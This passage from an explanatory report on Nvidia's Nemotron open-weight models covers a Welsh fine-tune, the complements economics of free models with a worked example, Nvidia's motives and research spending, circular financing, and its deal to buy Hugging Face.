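| Proceedings of the Welsh parliament | Professional translations | 19,600 | 7.2 million |
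| Long reasoning | Written by Nemotron 3 Super | 2,060 | 3.3 million |
| Welsh legislation | Professional translations | 17,900 | 2.6 million |
| British customs and norms | Written by a Qwen model from a public database | 1,410 | 1.4 million |
| The model's name and maker | Written by Nemotron 3 Super | 2,000 | 0.2 million |

The total is about 712 million tokens. About 98% of them came from Nvidia's published data, a translation of that data, or Super's own output. Only about 6% are in Welsh.

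Drayson picked the terminal examples by measuring how unsure Super was about each one. Super wrote the first 32 tokens of a response to each of 226,000 tasks, and the software computed the entropy at each token from the probabilities p of the 20 likeliest choices:

H = −Σ p log p

H is 0 when Super assigns all the probability to one token, and log 20, or about 3.0, when it assigns equal probability to all 20. Drayson averaged H over the 32 tokens and kept the 30,000 tasks with the highest averages, on the theory that a model learns most from what is unfamiliar to it.

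The mixture contains so much of Nvidia's data and text generated by Super because a model trained only on new material tends to forget older skills. Drayson also left Super's original weights unchanged and trained small additions to them, a method called LoRA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 1,024 numbers, LoRA trains 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The run took nine and a quarter hours on eight H200 chips.

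| Test | Questions or tasks | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N | Extra correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple science in Welsh | 50 | 54.0% | 72.0% | 9 |
| General knowledge in Welsh | 400 | 56.0% | 61.25% | 21 |
| Terminal tasks | 55 | 43.6% | 52.7% | 5 |
| School mathematics in English | 1,319 | 93.56% | 94.01% | 6 |

Jupiter-N also followed complex instructions about four percentage points better. Its mathematics score shows that it kept that skill, as intended. The Welsh and terminal gains are encouraging, but the tests are small, so luck could account for part of the gains. The Welsh tests are also adaptations of English ones, and Drayson had not yet had people review the model's Welsh extensively or check its grasp of British customs. Because the human-translated Welsh comes from parliament and the law, Jupiter-N may be worse at casual conversation.

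Jupiter-N's weights and all nine datasets are public, so a group in Ireland or the Basque Country could replace the Welsh material with its own and repeat the process. Some owners of closed models sell fine-tuning, so Drayson might have improved a closed model's Welsh too, but the result would have stayed on the owner's servers, and the owner could have withdrawn it. Drayson also could not have mixed in the model's original training data to protect its older skills, or published the finished weights.

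### Control by one company

Nvidia has so much control over Nemotron that a critic could fairly call the models open in name only. Nvidia has been willing to give up control elsewhere. *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had donated OpenShell, its software for running agents, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, where the companies that use OpenShell will help govern it.

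The objection is right about future models but much weaker for those already published. Nvidia cannot take back the files, and the licence for Nano and Super is explicitly irrevocable, except under its rule on lawsuits. OpenMDW-1.1 does not include the word "irrevocable", but it gives Nvidia no general right to cancel, and Chestek's scenario would require Nvidia to accuse a user of breaking the terms. Other groups also develop the models without Nvidia's help. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, for example, is a copy of Bolt converted for programs that run models on personal computers.

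If Nvidia stopped work on Nemotron, its users could keep running the existing models and post-train them as Drayson did. Keeping up with newer models would be much harder, because Nano's pretraining data ends in June 2025 and post-training is a poor way to teach a model several years of new facts. The users would eventually need a new base model, and they would have to pay for its pretraining themselves or find another company willing to do it.

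## Why a chip maker gives models away

Nemotron's users depend on Nvidia to keep paying for new base models, so its reasons for paying matter to them. Catanzaro told Interconnects that Nemotron is "actually a business decision", not charity. Chips and networks bring in nearly all of Nvidia's revenue, so the company has to recoup the cost of a free model mainly by selling more hardware.

### Complements

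Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In 1838, the French economist Augustin Cournot worked out how this affects prices, using the example of copper and zinc, which manufacturers combine to make brass. If each metal has a single seller, each seller gains from raising its own price but bears only part of the loss when higher prices reduce brass sales. Brass then costs more than it would if one company owned both metals, and the two sellers together earn less. In a 2002 essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky advised software companies to try to make their products' complements cheap, ideally by turning them into commodities that many suppliers sell at close to cost. One of his examples was IBM, which supported free software while it sold consulting.

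Chips and models are complements because nobody can run a model without a chip. *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert's August 2026 essay in Interconnects, applies this idea to both Nvidia and Meta. If Meta gave away a strong model, it would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, which make their money by selling tokens. Nvidia wants many companies to be able to produce their own tokens, since each of them would need chips. It therefore releases the data and code for training models as well as the models themselves.

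Other companies that gave models away have been disappointed. Lambert wrote in *What comes next with open models* that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build them, and that Meta's complements argument for Llama was hard to act on. But in the January interview, he told Catanzaro that only a company like Nvidia had an obvious business model for open models.

### A worked example

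All the numbers in this example are invented. Each unit of an AI service needs one unit of computing and the use of one model. Customers buy 100 − P units at price P. Computing costs 20 per unit to provide, and an extra use of the model costs nothing. One company sells the chips and adds a markup c, and another sells the model and adds a markup m:

price = 20 + c + m

units sold = 100 − price = 80 − c − m

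chip profit = c × (80 − c − m)

For any given model markup m, the chip seller earns the most by setting its chip markup at c = (80 − m) ÷ 2. Likewise, the model seller earns the most by setting m = (80 − c) ÷ 2. Both equations hold when each markup is 80 ÷ 3, or about 26.7. If the model is free, m is zero and the best chip markup is 40.

| | Both companies add a markup | The model is free |
|---|---|---|
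| Model markup | 26.7 | 0 |
| Chip markup | 26.7 | 40 |
| Price to customers | 73.3 | 60 |
| Units sold | 26.7 | 40 |
| Chip profit | 711 | 1,600 |
| Model profit | 711 | 0 |

When the model is free, the chip seller more than doubles its profit even though customers pay less. It would therefore gain from paying up to 889 to have someone build the model. The chip seller charges 60 and earns 1,600, the same as a single company that owned both products. The model seller loses its whole profit.

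The result changes if the free model also runs on rival chips. Suppose Nvidia is the chip seller and keeps its markup of 40, but supplies only a share of the 40 units. Its profit is that share of 1,600, which beats the original 711 only if the share is more than about 44%. Nvidia would normally need a larger share than that, because rivals would force the markup down too. If competition halved the markup to 20, the price would fall to 40 and customers would buy 60 units, but Nvidia would have to supply more than about 59% of them to come out ahead.

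### What the example leaves out

The example has only one model seller, while real ones compete. If competition has already pushed the model markup below 26.7, a free model removes less of it:

| Model markup before | Chip profit before | Gain from a free model | Share of use Nvidia must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7 | 711 | 889 | 44% |
| 10 | 1,225 | 375 | 77% |
| 5 | 1,406 | 194 | 88% |
| 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 100% |

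Free Chinese models are a serious problem for the complements argument. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others already give strong models away, so Nemotron doesn't lower the price of a model for customers willing to use them. Nemotron can make more difference where customers won't use Chinese models, or where closed models are so much better that their owners can charge a lot. But so far Nemotron isn't good enough to replace the closed models in the second case.

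The example also assumes that Nvidia can always make more chips. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, argues that computing power is in such short supply that the companies hosting open-weight models hardly compete on price and earn very large margins. If the industry in the example could supply only 26.7 units, the price would stay at 73.3 after the model became free. The 26.7 per unit that used to go to the model seller would go to whoever controlled the scarce chips, which could be Nvidia, if it raised its prices, or a cloud company that had already bought them.

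Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Its prices were therefore about four times its direct costs. The margin was 71.1% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 and 75.0% the year before, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report. Nvidia attributes the fall to its move from Hopper systems to complete Blackwell data-center systems and to a charge on chips meant for China. The margin has since returned only to about its earlier level, although free models improved greatly in between. Nvidia therefore doesn't seem to have used these models to raise its markup, and cloud companies may be keeping much of the benefit for now. If chips become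 plentiful, free models should increase Nvidia's sales more.

A chip maker can profit from designing models that need fewer chips. Suppose that, in the example, a new free model needs half as much computing, so the cost per unit of service falls from 20 to 10. The best markup per unit of service becomes 45, the price falls to 55 and customers buy 45 units. Nvidia's profit rises from 1,600 to 2,025, even though it supplies only 22.5 units of computing instead of 40. Each chip now does twice as much work, so it is worth more to the buyer and Nvidia can charge more for it. Nvidia couldn't raise its price in this way if the model ran equally fast on a rival's chips, so it has a good reason to fit its models to features such as NVFP4.

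A further omission is the cost of building the model, reportedly $26 billion for Nvidia's whole open-model effort, according to Interconnects.

### Free models on other companies' chips

In its annual report, Nvidia warned investors about open-source AI, saying that "if deployed on our competitors' platforms, it could reduce demand" for Nvidia's products. The warning appears among the year's main developments and challenges, next to possible shortages of energy and capital. Companies list many risks that never materialise, and this warning doesn't describe a strategy, but it does show that Nvidia's managers thought open models could hurt the company as well as help it, depending on whose chips ran them.

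When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Huawei had software ready the same day to run it on Ascend chips. Developers tend to choose a combination of model and chip that already works. Nvidia benefited from this for years because researchers wrote their code for CUDA first. If the most popular open-weight models came out with their best software support on Huawei's chips, Huawei could benefit in the same way. Nemotron favors Nvidia's chips instead. Nvidia states in the documentation for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning that its models are "designed and/or optimized to run on NVIDIA GPU-accelerated systems".

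In July, Huang called Kimi and similar Chinese models "excellent" and urged Washington to embrace them instead of banning them, according to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that made its money from models would have welcomed a ban on free competitors, but for Nvidia, an American business that runs Kimi on Nvidia chips is as good a customer as one that runs Nemotron. Chinese models therefore threaten Nvidia most where Huawei can sell many chips, mainly in China. Nemotron can do little there while American rules keep Nvidia's best chips out.

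Closed models can move to other chips too. Google trains Gemini on its own TPU chips, and Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips. AInauten's *Why everyone from OpenAI to SpaceX is building their own chips*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI is developing an inference chip called Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom. Designing a chip mainly pays off for a company with a huge amount of repetitive work and plenty of capital. For example, with invented figures, if a design costs $2 billion and cuts a company's computing bill by 20%, the company has to spend at least $10 billion on computing to recover the cost. OpenAI can spend that much, but a hospital group that runs its own copy of Nemotron can't.

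Lambert sees Nvidia's central financial interest in open models as keeping AI from ending up in the hands of a few companies. Each of those companies would be large enough to design its own chips and to bargain hard with Nvidia. The largest cloud companies already account for about 56% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Thousands of smaller customers would be easier to keep and less able to demand discounts.

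The weakness in this reasoning is that many smaller companies rent their computing from the same large clouds. In an October post on Nvidia's European customers, Briski lists Google Cloud among the partners that help businesses post-train Nemotron, and Google Cloud rents out TPUs as well as Nvidia chips. A cloud company could adapt an open-weight model to its own chips and offer the result cheaply to everyone. Nemotron's licence would not prevent this. So open models could spread the use of AI over many companies while a few clouds still decided which chips to buy. Nvidia's defence works best if the models also run noticeably better on its hardware, or if customers buy their own machines.

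### Learning which chips to build

Catanzaro puts another reason first, which is that Nvidia has to decide years in advance which calculations its chips should speed up, and the right choice depends on how people will build models. In Nemotron 3, for example, the number formats and mixture-of-experts design both affect the balance between arithmetic, memory and communication. Nvidia can't learn everything it needs from its customers. Catanzaro told Interconnects that a company such as Meta helps as much as it can, but that the most useful findings are expensive to obtain and closely guarded. Briski has also described building models as a way to test the limits of Nvidia's own systems.

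Four-bit training is the best example of what Nvidia gets from this. Most developers train at higher precision and compress the finished model. According to ByteByteGo, a newsletter for software engineers that interviewed Catanzaro in 2026, Nvidia trained in four bits from the start because it knew its Blackwell chips would have fast four-bit hardware. The model team could then find out which parts of a network tolerate such low precision, which helps Nvidia decide what later chips need.

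Sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, is a less successful case. Nvidia's chips have had hardware for sparse networks since the Ampere generation of 2020, but Catanzaro thinks people don't use it enough. A chip maker without a model team would find it hard to tell whether the feature is useless or nobody has yet worked out how to train for it, but Nvidia can test this with its own models.

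These reasons explain why Nvidia builds models, but not obviously why it publishes them. Google designs its TPUs alongside Gemini and keeps Gemini's weights private. According to ByteByteGo, Catanzaro says that researchers can easily fool themselves about a private model, while releasing it publicly exposes it to real users and keeps the team in touch with other researchers. Nvidia also has no equivalent of ChatGPT, through which OpenAI constantly learns what people want from a model.

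This answer is only partly convincing. People who run Nemotron on their own machines don't automatically send anything back to Nvidia, and Lambert points out that the most valuable uses of open models happen on private infrastructure. Catanzaro himself said in January that Nvidia had a lot of work to do to learn from outside users. The coalition could help, since Cursor or Perplexity can report failures that Nvidia would otherwise miss.

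Publication may also influence what other developers build. Nvidia published its results on mixing attention with Mamba layers in 2024, and ByteByteGo reports that other laboratories, including the makers of Qwen and Kimi, have since moved in the same direction. Whether or not Nvidia caused this shift, it benefits, because its next chips are more likely to suit designs it has already studied. It could also try to spread sparsity by releasing a good model that depends on it.

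### More kinds of customer

Catanzaro's second reason is that Nvidia can sell more whenever AI spreads, no matter who spreads it. He compared AI with the internet, which retailers and hospitals could adapt to very different uses because the underlying technology was open. Nvidia expects companies to adapt AI in the same way if they can change the model.

*Business*, the opening part of Nvidia's annual report, says the company has sped up its open releases "in support of market development" and wants businesses, governments and start-ups to use the models to develop and run applications "on our platform". *英伟达：开源 AI 正掀起一场软件界的工业革命* (杨, 2026) reports that Briski compared open models at the December conference to CUDA-X, Nvidia's collection of software libraries for its chips. The comparison is useful because the libraries make the chips easier to use for particular jobs, such as simulation or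 data analysis, and Nvidia doesn't need each one to make a profit.

AlexNet is Catanzaro's favourite precedent, because nobody at Nvidia could have ordered the academics who invented it to do so. He wants the next graduate student with such an idea to have good models and data to work with. This also explains why Nvidia publishes expensive experiments on how to mix training data, which a company that made its money selling models would probably keep secret.

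There is some evidence that businesses are using Nemotron. Briski names SAP, Shopify, Salesforce, Dassault Systèmes and the advertising company WPP among those building on its models and datasets. She also lists CoreWeave and Nebius among the partners that help businesses adapt them. Both companies rent out Nvidia chips, so they gain from every business they persuade to run its own model. But Nvidia doesn't report how much computing these companies use for Nemotron, or how much of it they would have bought anyway to run something else.

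According to 杨, Briski told the audience that CodeRabbit, a company that reviews code with AI, had fine-tuned a Nemotron model for only $100. Such a low price is excellent advertising for Nemotron, but fine-tuning at that price sells hardly any chips. Nearly all the revenue has to come later, from inference, when businesses use the adapted model on a large scale.

Interconnects describes a future in which Nvidia creates chip demand worth far more than the models cost. Lambert thinks a more modest future is likelier, in which closed models keep the most valuable work, such as software engineering and drug discovery, and open models handle many specialised jobs, such as repetitive tasks on a company's private data. Training is also becoming so complicated that most companies prefer to fine-tune someone else's model and have less use for a full training recipe. Nvidia would still sell chips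 in this future, but the extra sales might not justify spending as much as a frontier laboratory does. Catanzaro acknowledged that growth in AI does not automatically mean growth for Nvidia.

Nvidia has no reason to choose between large and small customers, the analyst Ben Thompson argues in the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories*. Huang had given one talk to American cloud companies and a very different one to Taiwanese manufacturers and the businesses they supply, and Thompson concluded that Nvidia wants to sell to both audiences. Open models are more useful to the second, which usually has no frontier model of its own.

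### Governments and companies that want control

Some customers can't use a closed model at any price. A defence ministry may not be able to send documents to a foreign company's servers, and a bank may need to keep using the same model for years. A free model that runs on their own machines creates new demand from these customers. The worked example doesn't include this effect, because every customer in it will buy if the price is low enough.

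Nvidia has made control a large part of its sales pitch, both in Briski's October post for Europeans and in its December slogan, "own your own intelligence". Drayson's Jupiter-N is a small example of a model that a commercial developer might never have made.

Nvidia also uses open models to sell particular machines. In *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source*, Delgado (2026) recommends them together with RTX Spark laptops, DGX Spark desktops and the larger DGX Station. Companies can run the models on these machines and retrain them on their own data. The post also advertises models that compete with Nvidia's own, as one would expect from a company that cares more about selling the computer than about whose model runs on it.

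A government that replaces an American model service with Nvidia's models, running on Nvidia's chips, is still quite dependent on the United States. Washington could refuse an export licence for the government's next order of chips, and Nvidia could stop releasing models. The dependence is milder, though, because neither could take away the chips and weights the government already has. A European ministry would probably find this worth paying for, although "sovereign" overstates how independent it would be.

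### The conflict with OpenAI, Anthropic and other large customers

In the worked example, the free model reduces the model seller's profit from 711 to zero. Real model sellers include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose use of computing adds to demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also invested in AI model makers. If open models took away most of these companies' income, they would have less to spend on chips.

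On Nvidia's podcast, host Noah Kravitz asked Catanzaro and Jonathan Cohen, another Nvidia research executive, why the company builds models when it already works with nearly every major model builder. Huang's usual answer was that open and proprietary models don't compete. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open," he said at the March conference, as Briski reported. Catanzaro has also praised closed services and told ByteByteGo that Nvidia does not want to compete with the companies that build on its models. That should reassure Perplexity more than OpenAI, which sells its own models.

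Huang was less neutral in July 2026, when the White House was considering how to respond to advanced Chinese models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that he published a letter from 25 companies defending open-weight models and warning Washington against restricting them too much. According to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Palantir signed it and Anthropic did not. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending* put OpenAI and Anthropic on one side of the dispute and almost everyone else in the industry on the other. Nvidia thus campaigned for a policy that helps freely available models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important companies in its market.

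Microsoft signed even though it owns a large stake in OpenAI. But it also rents out computing, which customers need for both open and closed models. Nvidia's large customers are therefore divided on open models, and a cloud company may even share Nvidia's interest in cheap models. Nvidia's interests conflict most with those of companies that earn most of their money from models.

There is little sign so far that the conflict has hurt Nvidia much. One reason is that chips are scarce. Lambert writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity that smaller inference companies struggle to get enough, and companies that need chips this badly are unlikely to turn down Nvidia's in protest. Another reason is that Nemotron is well behind the best closed models, so it takes few of their customers. But if Nemotron 4 came close to the frontier just as chips became plentiful, OpenAI and Anthropic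 would have more reason to buy elsewhere and could do so more easily.

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes approvingly, thinks American open models lag because the most talented researchers work at a few closed laboratories and Meta, and the rest are spread over a hundred start-ups. This explanation is simpler than the cynical one, that Nvidia wants Nemotron to be good enough for ordinary businesses but not good enough to upset its best customers, and there is no evidence that Nvidia holds its models back. The coalition pools the efforts of several companies, which is a sensible response to the problem Patel describes.

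### The export rules of November 2026

American export controls had nearly closed the Chinese market to Nvidia's best chips well before the coalition began. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. Nvidia reported only about $60 million in revenue from the H20 licences it received that August. In February 2026 it was granted a licence for small numbers of the more powerful H200, but it had earned nothing from that licence by the time of its annual report.

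Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Before the rule took effect, 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) listed new export rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia. Lambert and Brand's podcast notes cite a report by The Information, published ten days after the rule took effect, on Nvidia vetting the customer lists of smaller AI clouds.

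These controls may have made Nvidia's latest pitch more urgent, but they can't explain why it began giving models away. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, connects the pitch with the controls. Rental prices for GPUs in Asia had fallen, and Nvidia wanted everyone to run models locally instead. The connection is plausible, since a company that loses one group of customers will look harder for others. But Nvidia had already made much the same pitch to Europeans in October, and it had formed the coalition eight months before the rule. It also had plenty of buyers. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, reported that Nvidia's sales forecast for the next quarter excluded China and was still 12% above the quarter just ended.

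The rule could still make Nemotron more valuable to Nvidia. Chinese developers supply most of the best free models that people outside China run on Nvidia's chips. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). With fewer good Chinese models to complement its chips, Nvidia would have to provide more models itself. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips also have a strong reason to tune their models for Huawei's, which is the danger the annual report warns about.

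### Stated and inferred motives

Most of these motives could justify building a model, but they differ in how well they explain giving it away.

| Motive | Who gives it | Reason to build models | Reason to publish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning for chip design | Catanzaro and Briski | Strong | Moderate |
| More kinds of customer | Catanzaro and the annual report | Moderate, since other companies' free models also help | Strong |
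| Control for governments and companies | Nvidia's marketing | Moderate, for the same reason | Strong |
| Cheaper complements | Lambert | Moderate, for the same reason | Strong |
| Keeping open models on Nvidia's chips | Inferred from the annual report's warning | Strong | Strong |
| Less dependence on a few large customers | Lambert | Moderate | Strong |

Nvidia's own account is fairly credible because it is openly self-interested. Catanzaro said Nvidia invests in Nemotron because its business needs to understand AI, when he could have talked only about science and access. But as a research executive, he has an interest in ranking research first among Nvidia's reasons. The annual report is a useful check because misleading investors can have legal consequences. It describes the open releases as a way to develop the market.

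The timing also suggests that learning isn't the whole explanation. Nvidia has trained large language models since at least 2019 and has needed to understand them throughout. Its big increase in open releases came in 2025, when Meta's support for open models was fading and DeepSeek had made Chinese ones popular. Catanzaro told Interconnects that during that year Nvidia came to understand the benefits of openness better and made investments it had been "a little gun-shy" about. The change in the supply of free models explains the increase better than Nvidia's longstanding need to understand them.

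Lambert's claim that Nvidia wants to weaken the companies that buy most of its chips is harder to test. Nvidia would be unlikely to say so publicly, so its silence isn't evidence for or against the claim. The motive fits Nvidia's incentives well, but so far the only direct support comes from analysts reasoning about those incentives. The explanation that Nvidia wants cheaper complements to its chips requires less guesswork, because Catanzaro's second reason is nearly the same idea in friendlier language.

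The balance between these motives matters more now that Huang has gone. Lambert thinks Nvidia has the same financial interest in open models as before, but that its generous funding of them "will very likely dry up". A chief executive who wanted to save money would find it hard to cut the work that guides chip design, because mistakes in chip design could damage the main business for years. Publishing the training data, supporting outside developers and running a coalition would be easier to cut, because their benefits are slow to arrive and hard to measure. Nvidia could then keep training Nemotron models for its own engineers but release fewer of them, or release the weights without the data.

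## What Nvidia spends and what it owns

Nvidia reports its research spending as a single total, so nobody outside the company can tell how much a new chief executive would save by cutting open models. The most quoted figure for spending on them is $26 billion over five years, which WIRED reported in March 2026, citing a financial filing and saying executives had confirmed it. Nvidia's accounts do list $26 billion, but as the total of its agreements to rent computing from cloud companies, and Nvidia doesn't mention open models there.

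### The $26 billion

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* lists $27.0 billion of multi-year cloud agreements at 25 January 2026, up from $26.0 billion three months earlier. The agreements are "to support the growing needs of our research and development efforts". By 26 April the total was $30 billion, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which describes the agreements as only "primarily" for research and notes that the capacity could still shrink or end early.

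WIRED's number very probably comes from this item, because the amount matches the October total exactly and the period fits. Of the $30 billion total in April, Nvidia expected to pay $6 billion by January 2027, $7 billion in each of the next two years, and $5 billion and then $3 billion in the two years after that, which leaves only $2 billion for later.

If so, the $26 billion popularly described as a budget for open models is a budget for all kinds of research, and could be too high as an estimate for open models. Nvidia also develops software for self-driving cars, robots and scientific simulation, and its engineers need computing to design chips. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out the salaries of the 500 or so people who work on Nemotron, the computers that Nvidia owns and any data it buys.

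The executives' confirmation is the best evidence for the larger claim. They would know whether most of the rented capacity went to models that Nvidia publishes, and it plausibly did, because training large models takes far more computing than most research. But they may have confirmed the total without confirming every use of it, and Nvidia still didn't single out open models in the April filing. The safer conclusion is that Nvidia had committed about $26 billion to rented computing, mainly for research, and that open models use an unknown but probably large share.

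Nvidia could easily afford to spend the whole sum on open models. Spread over five years, it comes to $5.2 billion a year. The table compares that with Nvidia's figures for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026.

| Nvidia in fiscal 2026 | Amount | $5.2 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $215.9 billion | 2.4% |
| Share repurchases and dividends | $41.1 billion | 13% |
| Research and development | $18.5 billion | 28% |
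| Investments in private companies and infrastructure funds | $17.5 billion | 30% |

Nvidia has grown so fast since then that most of these shares are already out of date. It spent $6.3 billion on research in the quarter to April 2026. It reported returning $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, more than the five-year sum. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

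Cutting open models would therefore barely change Nvidia's profits. A manager who looked only at the research budget, where computing is the fastest-growing cost, might still want to cut them. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's research spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 79%, while spending on pay and benefits rose by 29%.

### What the shared model might cost

Nvidia supplies the computing for the shared model through DGX Cloud and presumably bears most of the cost. That cost is not public, and neither is whether Mistral AI pays part of it or contributes only its researchers' time.

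A rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, the size reported for the largest Nemotron 4 model. Suppose also that a tenth of them are active, as in Nemotron 3, and that it trains on 25 trillion tokens, as Super did:

6 × 100 billion × 25 trillion = 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

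If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour, that costs $21 million. Catanzaro estimates that the model itself takes less than a third of the computing used in development, which would put the total above $60 million.

The speed and the rent are guesses, and a training run that breaks down twice, as Ultra's did, costs more. But even ten times the estimated cost would be about 2% of $26 billion, so that money must pay for far more than the coalition's first model.

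### Nvidia's stakes in the members

Nvidia also invests in some of the companies that help it with Nemotron. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote in October that Nvidia already backed coalition member Reflection AI and was discussing either a takeover or a bigger investment. Nvidia also invested in the 2025 funding rounds of Mistral AI, Cursor and Thinking Machines Lab. How much it invested is harder to establish, because its accounts give totals for private investments without listing the companies.

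A stake in a member gives Nvidia a second way to profit from that member's success, and it gives the member a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia. These incentives probably help the coalition get work done. They also make membership weaker evidence that independent companies compared the alternatives and preferred Nemotron, because a start-up that depends on Nvidia for chips and money would find it awkward to refuse an invitation.

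If Nvidia took over Reflection AI, it might give the company's researchers much more computing than they could afford alone. But the coalition would lose an independent developer, and there would be one fewer American company likely to carry on with open models if Nvidia stopped.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia buys new shares in a start-up for $1 billion. The start-up spends $800 million of this renting computing power from a cloud company. Assume for simplicity that the cloud company spends all $800 million on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost Nvidia $200 million.

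| Step | Nvidia's cash | What Nvidia records |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the shares | −$1,000 million | An asset worth $1,000 million |
| The start-up rents computing | No change | Nothing |
| The cloud company buys chips | +$800 million | Revenue of $800 million |
| Nvidia pays to have the chips made | −$200 million | Costs of $200 million |
| Total | −$400 million | Gross profit of $600 million, and the shares |

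Nvidia has $400 million less cash but reports a gross profit of $600 million, because buying shares doesn't count as an expense. If the start-up fails, Nvidia writes off the shares and has lost $400 million overall. It records the write-off under "other income", separately from its operating profit, so the original sale still looks as profitable as any other.

Critics of such deals worry that they make demand look stronger than it is. Part of the revenue is the supplier's own money coming back, and it stops when the supplier stops investing. This concern applies less when the sales would have happened without the investment. A start-up with plenty of other investors would have rented the same computing anyway, and if chips are scarce, another customer would probably have bought them. In those cases the investment adds nothing to Nvidia's revenue, and a failed start-up costs Nvidia the full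 $1 billion, since it could have made the $600 million profit without investing.

Nvidia invests in its own customers. It told shareholders in its annual report that the $17.5 billion it put into private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026 went partly to "AI model makers that purchase our products directly or through CSPs" (cloud service providers). Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of the money came back as sales.

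The sum was about 8% of that year's revenue and a fifth of the increase over the year before. Even if all of it had returned to Nvidia as revenue, the rest of Nvidia's revenue would still have grown by about half. The investments could have raised revenue by more than the sum itself, though, because a start-up with Nvidia's backing can raise more money from others and spend that on chips too. Nvidia also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of its partners' leases in exchange for warrants, which are rights to buy their shares. The partners set aside $712 million to reduce the risk to Nvidia.

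Nvidia's investments then grew much faster than its sales. In the quarter to April 2026 it spent $18.6 billion on private securities, more than in the whole previous year and equal to 23% of the quarter's revenue. It expected to invest another $27 billion by the end of January 2027, subject to conditions, separate from the $27.0 billion of cloud agreements. Gains on shares made up $15.9 billion of the quarter's $69.9 billion in pre-tax profit, so Nvidia's reported earnings now depend noticeably on the value of other companies.

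Closed-model developers probably account for more of this than the coalition does. Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful part of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue by renting computing from its customers. Nvidia didn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Nvidia said in the same annual report that it was finalising an investment in OpenAI. By October, Nvidia's investments included both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

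In its annual report, Nvidia justifies the investments as support for its "technology roadmap and the broader AI ecosystem". It also warns that the start-ups may never become profitable and that Nvidia may not earn a return. The warning fairly describes the risk to the money Nvidia invests, but doesn't address the criticism about how much of its revenue depends on that money.

Telephone-equipment makers such as Lucent had a similar problem in the late 1990s. They lent customers the money to buy their equipment and lost heavily when many of those customers went bankrupt. Nvidia is much better protected. Its operations brought in $50.3 billion in cash in the April quarter, and it had only about $8.5 billion of debt. If many AI start-ups failed at once, Nvidia could survive the lost investments, but the lost chip sales would hurt more.

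Nemotron probably involves another circular flow of money. Cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia rents computing from cloud companies for its research. Nvidia can record a chip sale on delivery, but it pays the rent over several years. If cloud companies bought chips partly to serve Nvidia, then Nvidia will in effect return some of today's revenue through its future research spending. This can explain only a small part of Nvidia's growth, because the rent totals $30 billion over more than five years and Nvidia's revenue is now above $100 billion a quarter.

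### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts Nemotron and most of the competing open-weight models. The exact price, $12,930,300,000, looks like a joke, because 129303 is the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji, the company's logo. About $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees as shares meant to keep them at the company, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The total is about ten days of Nvidia's revenue at its October rate.

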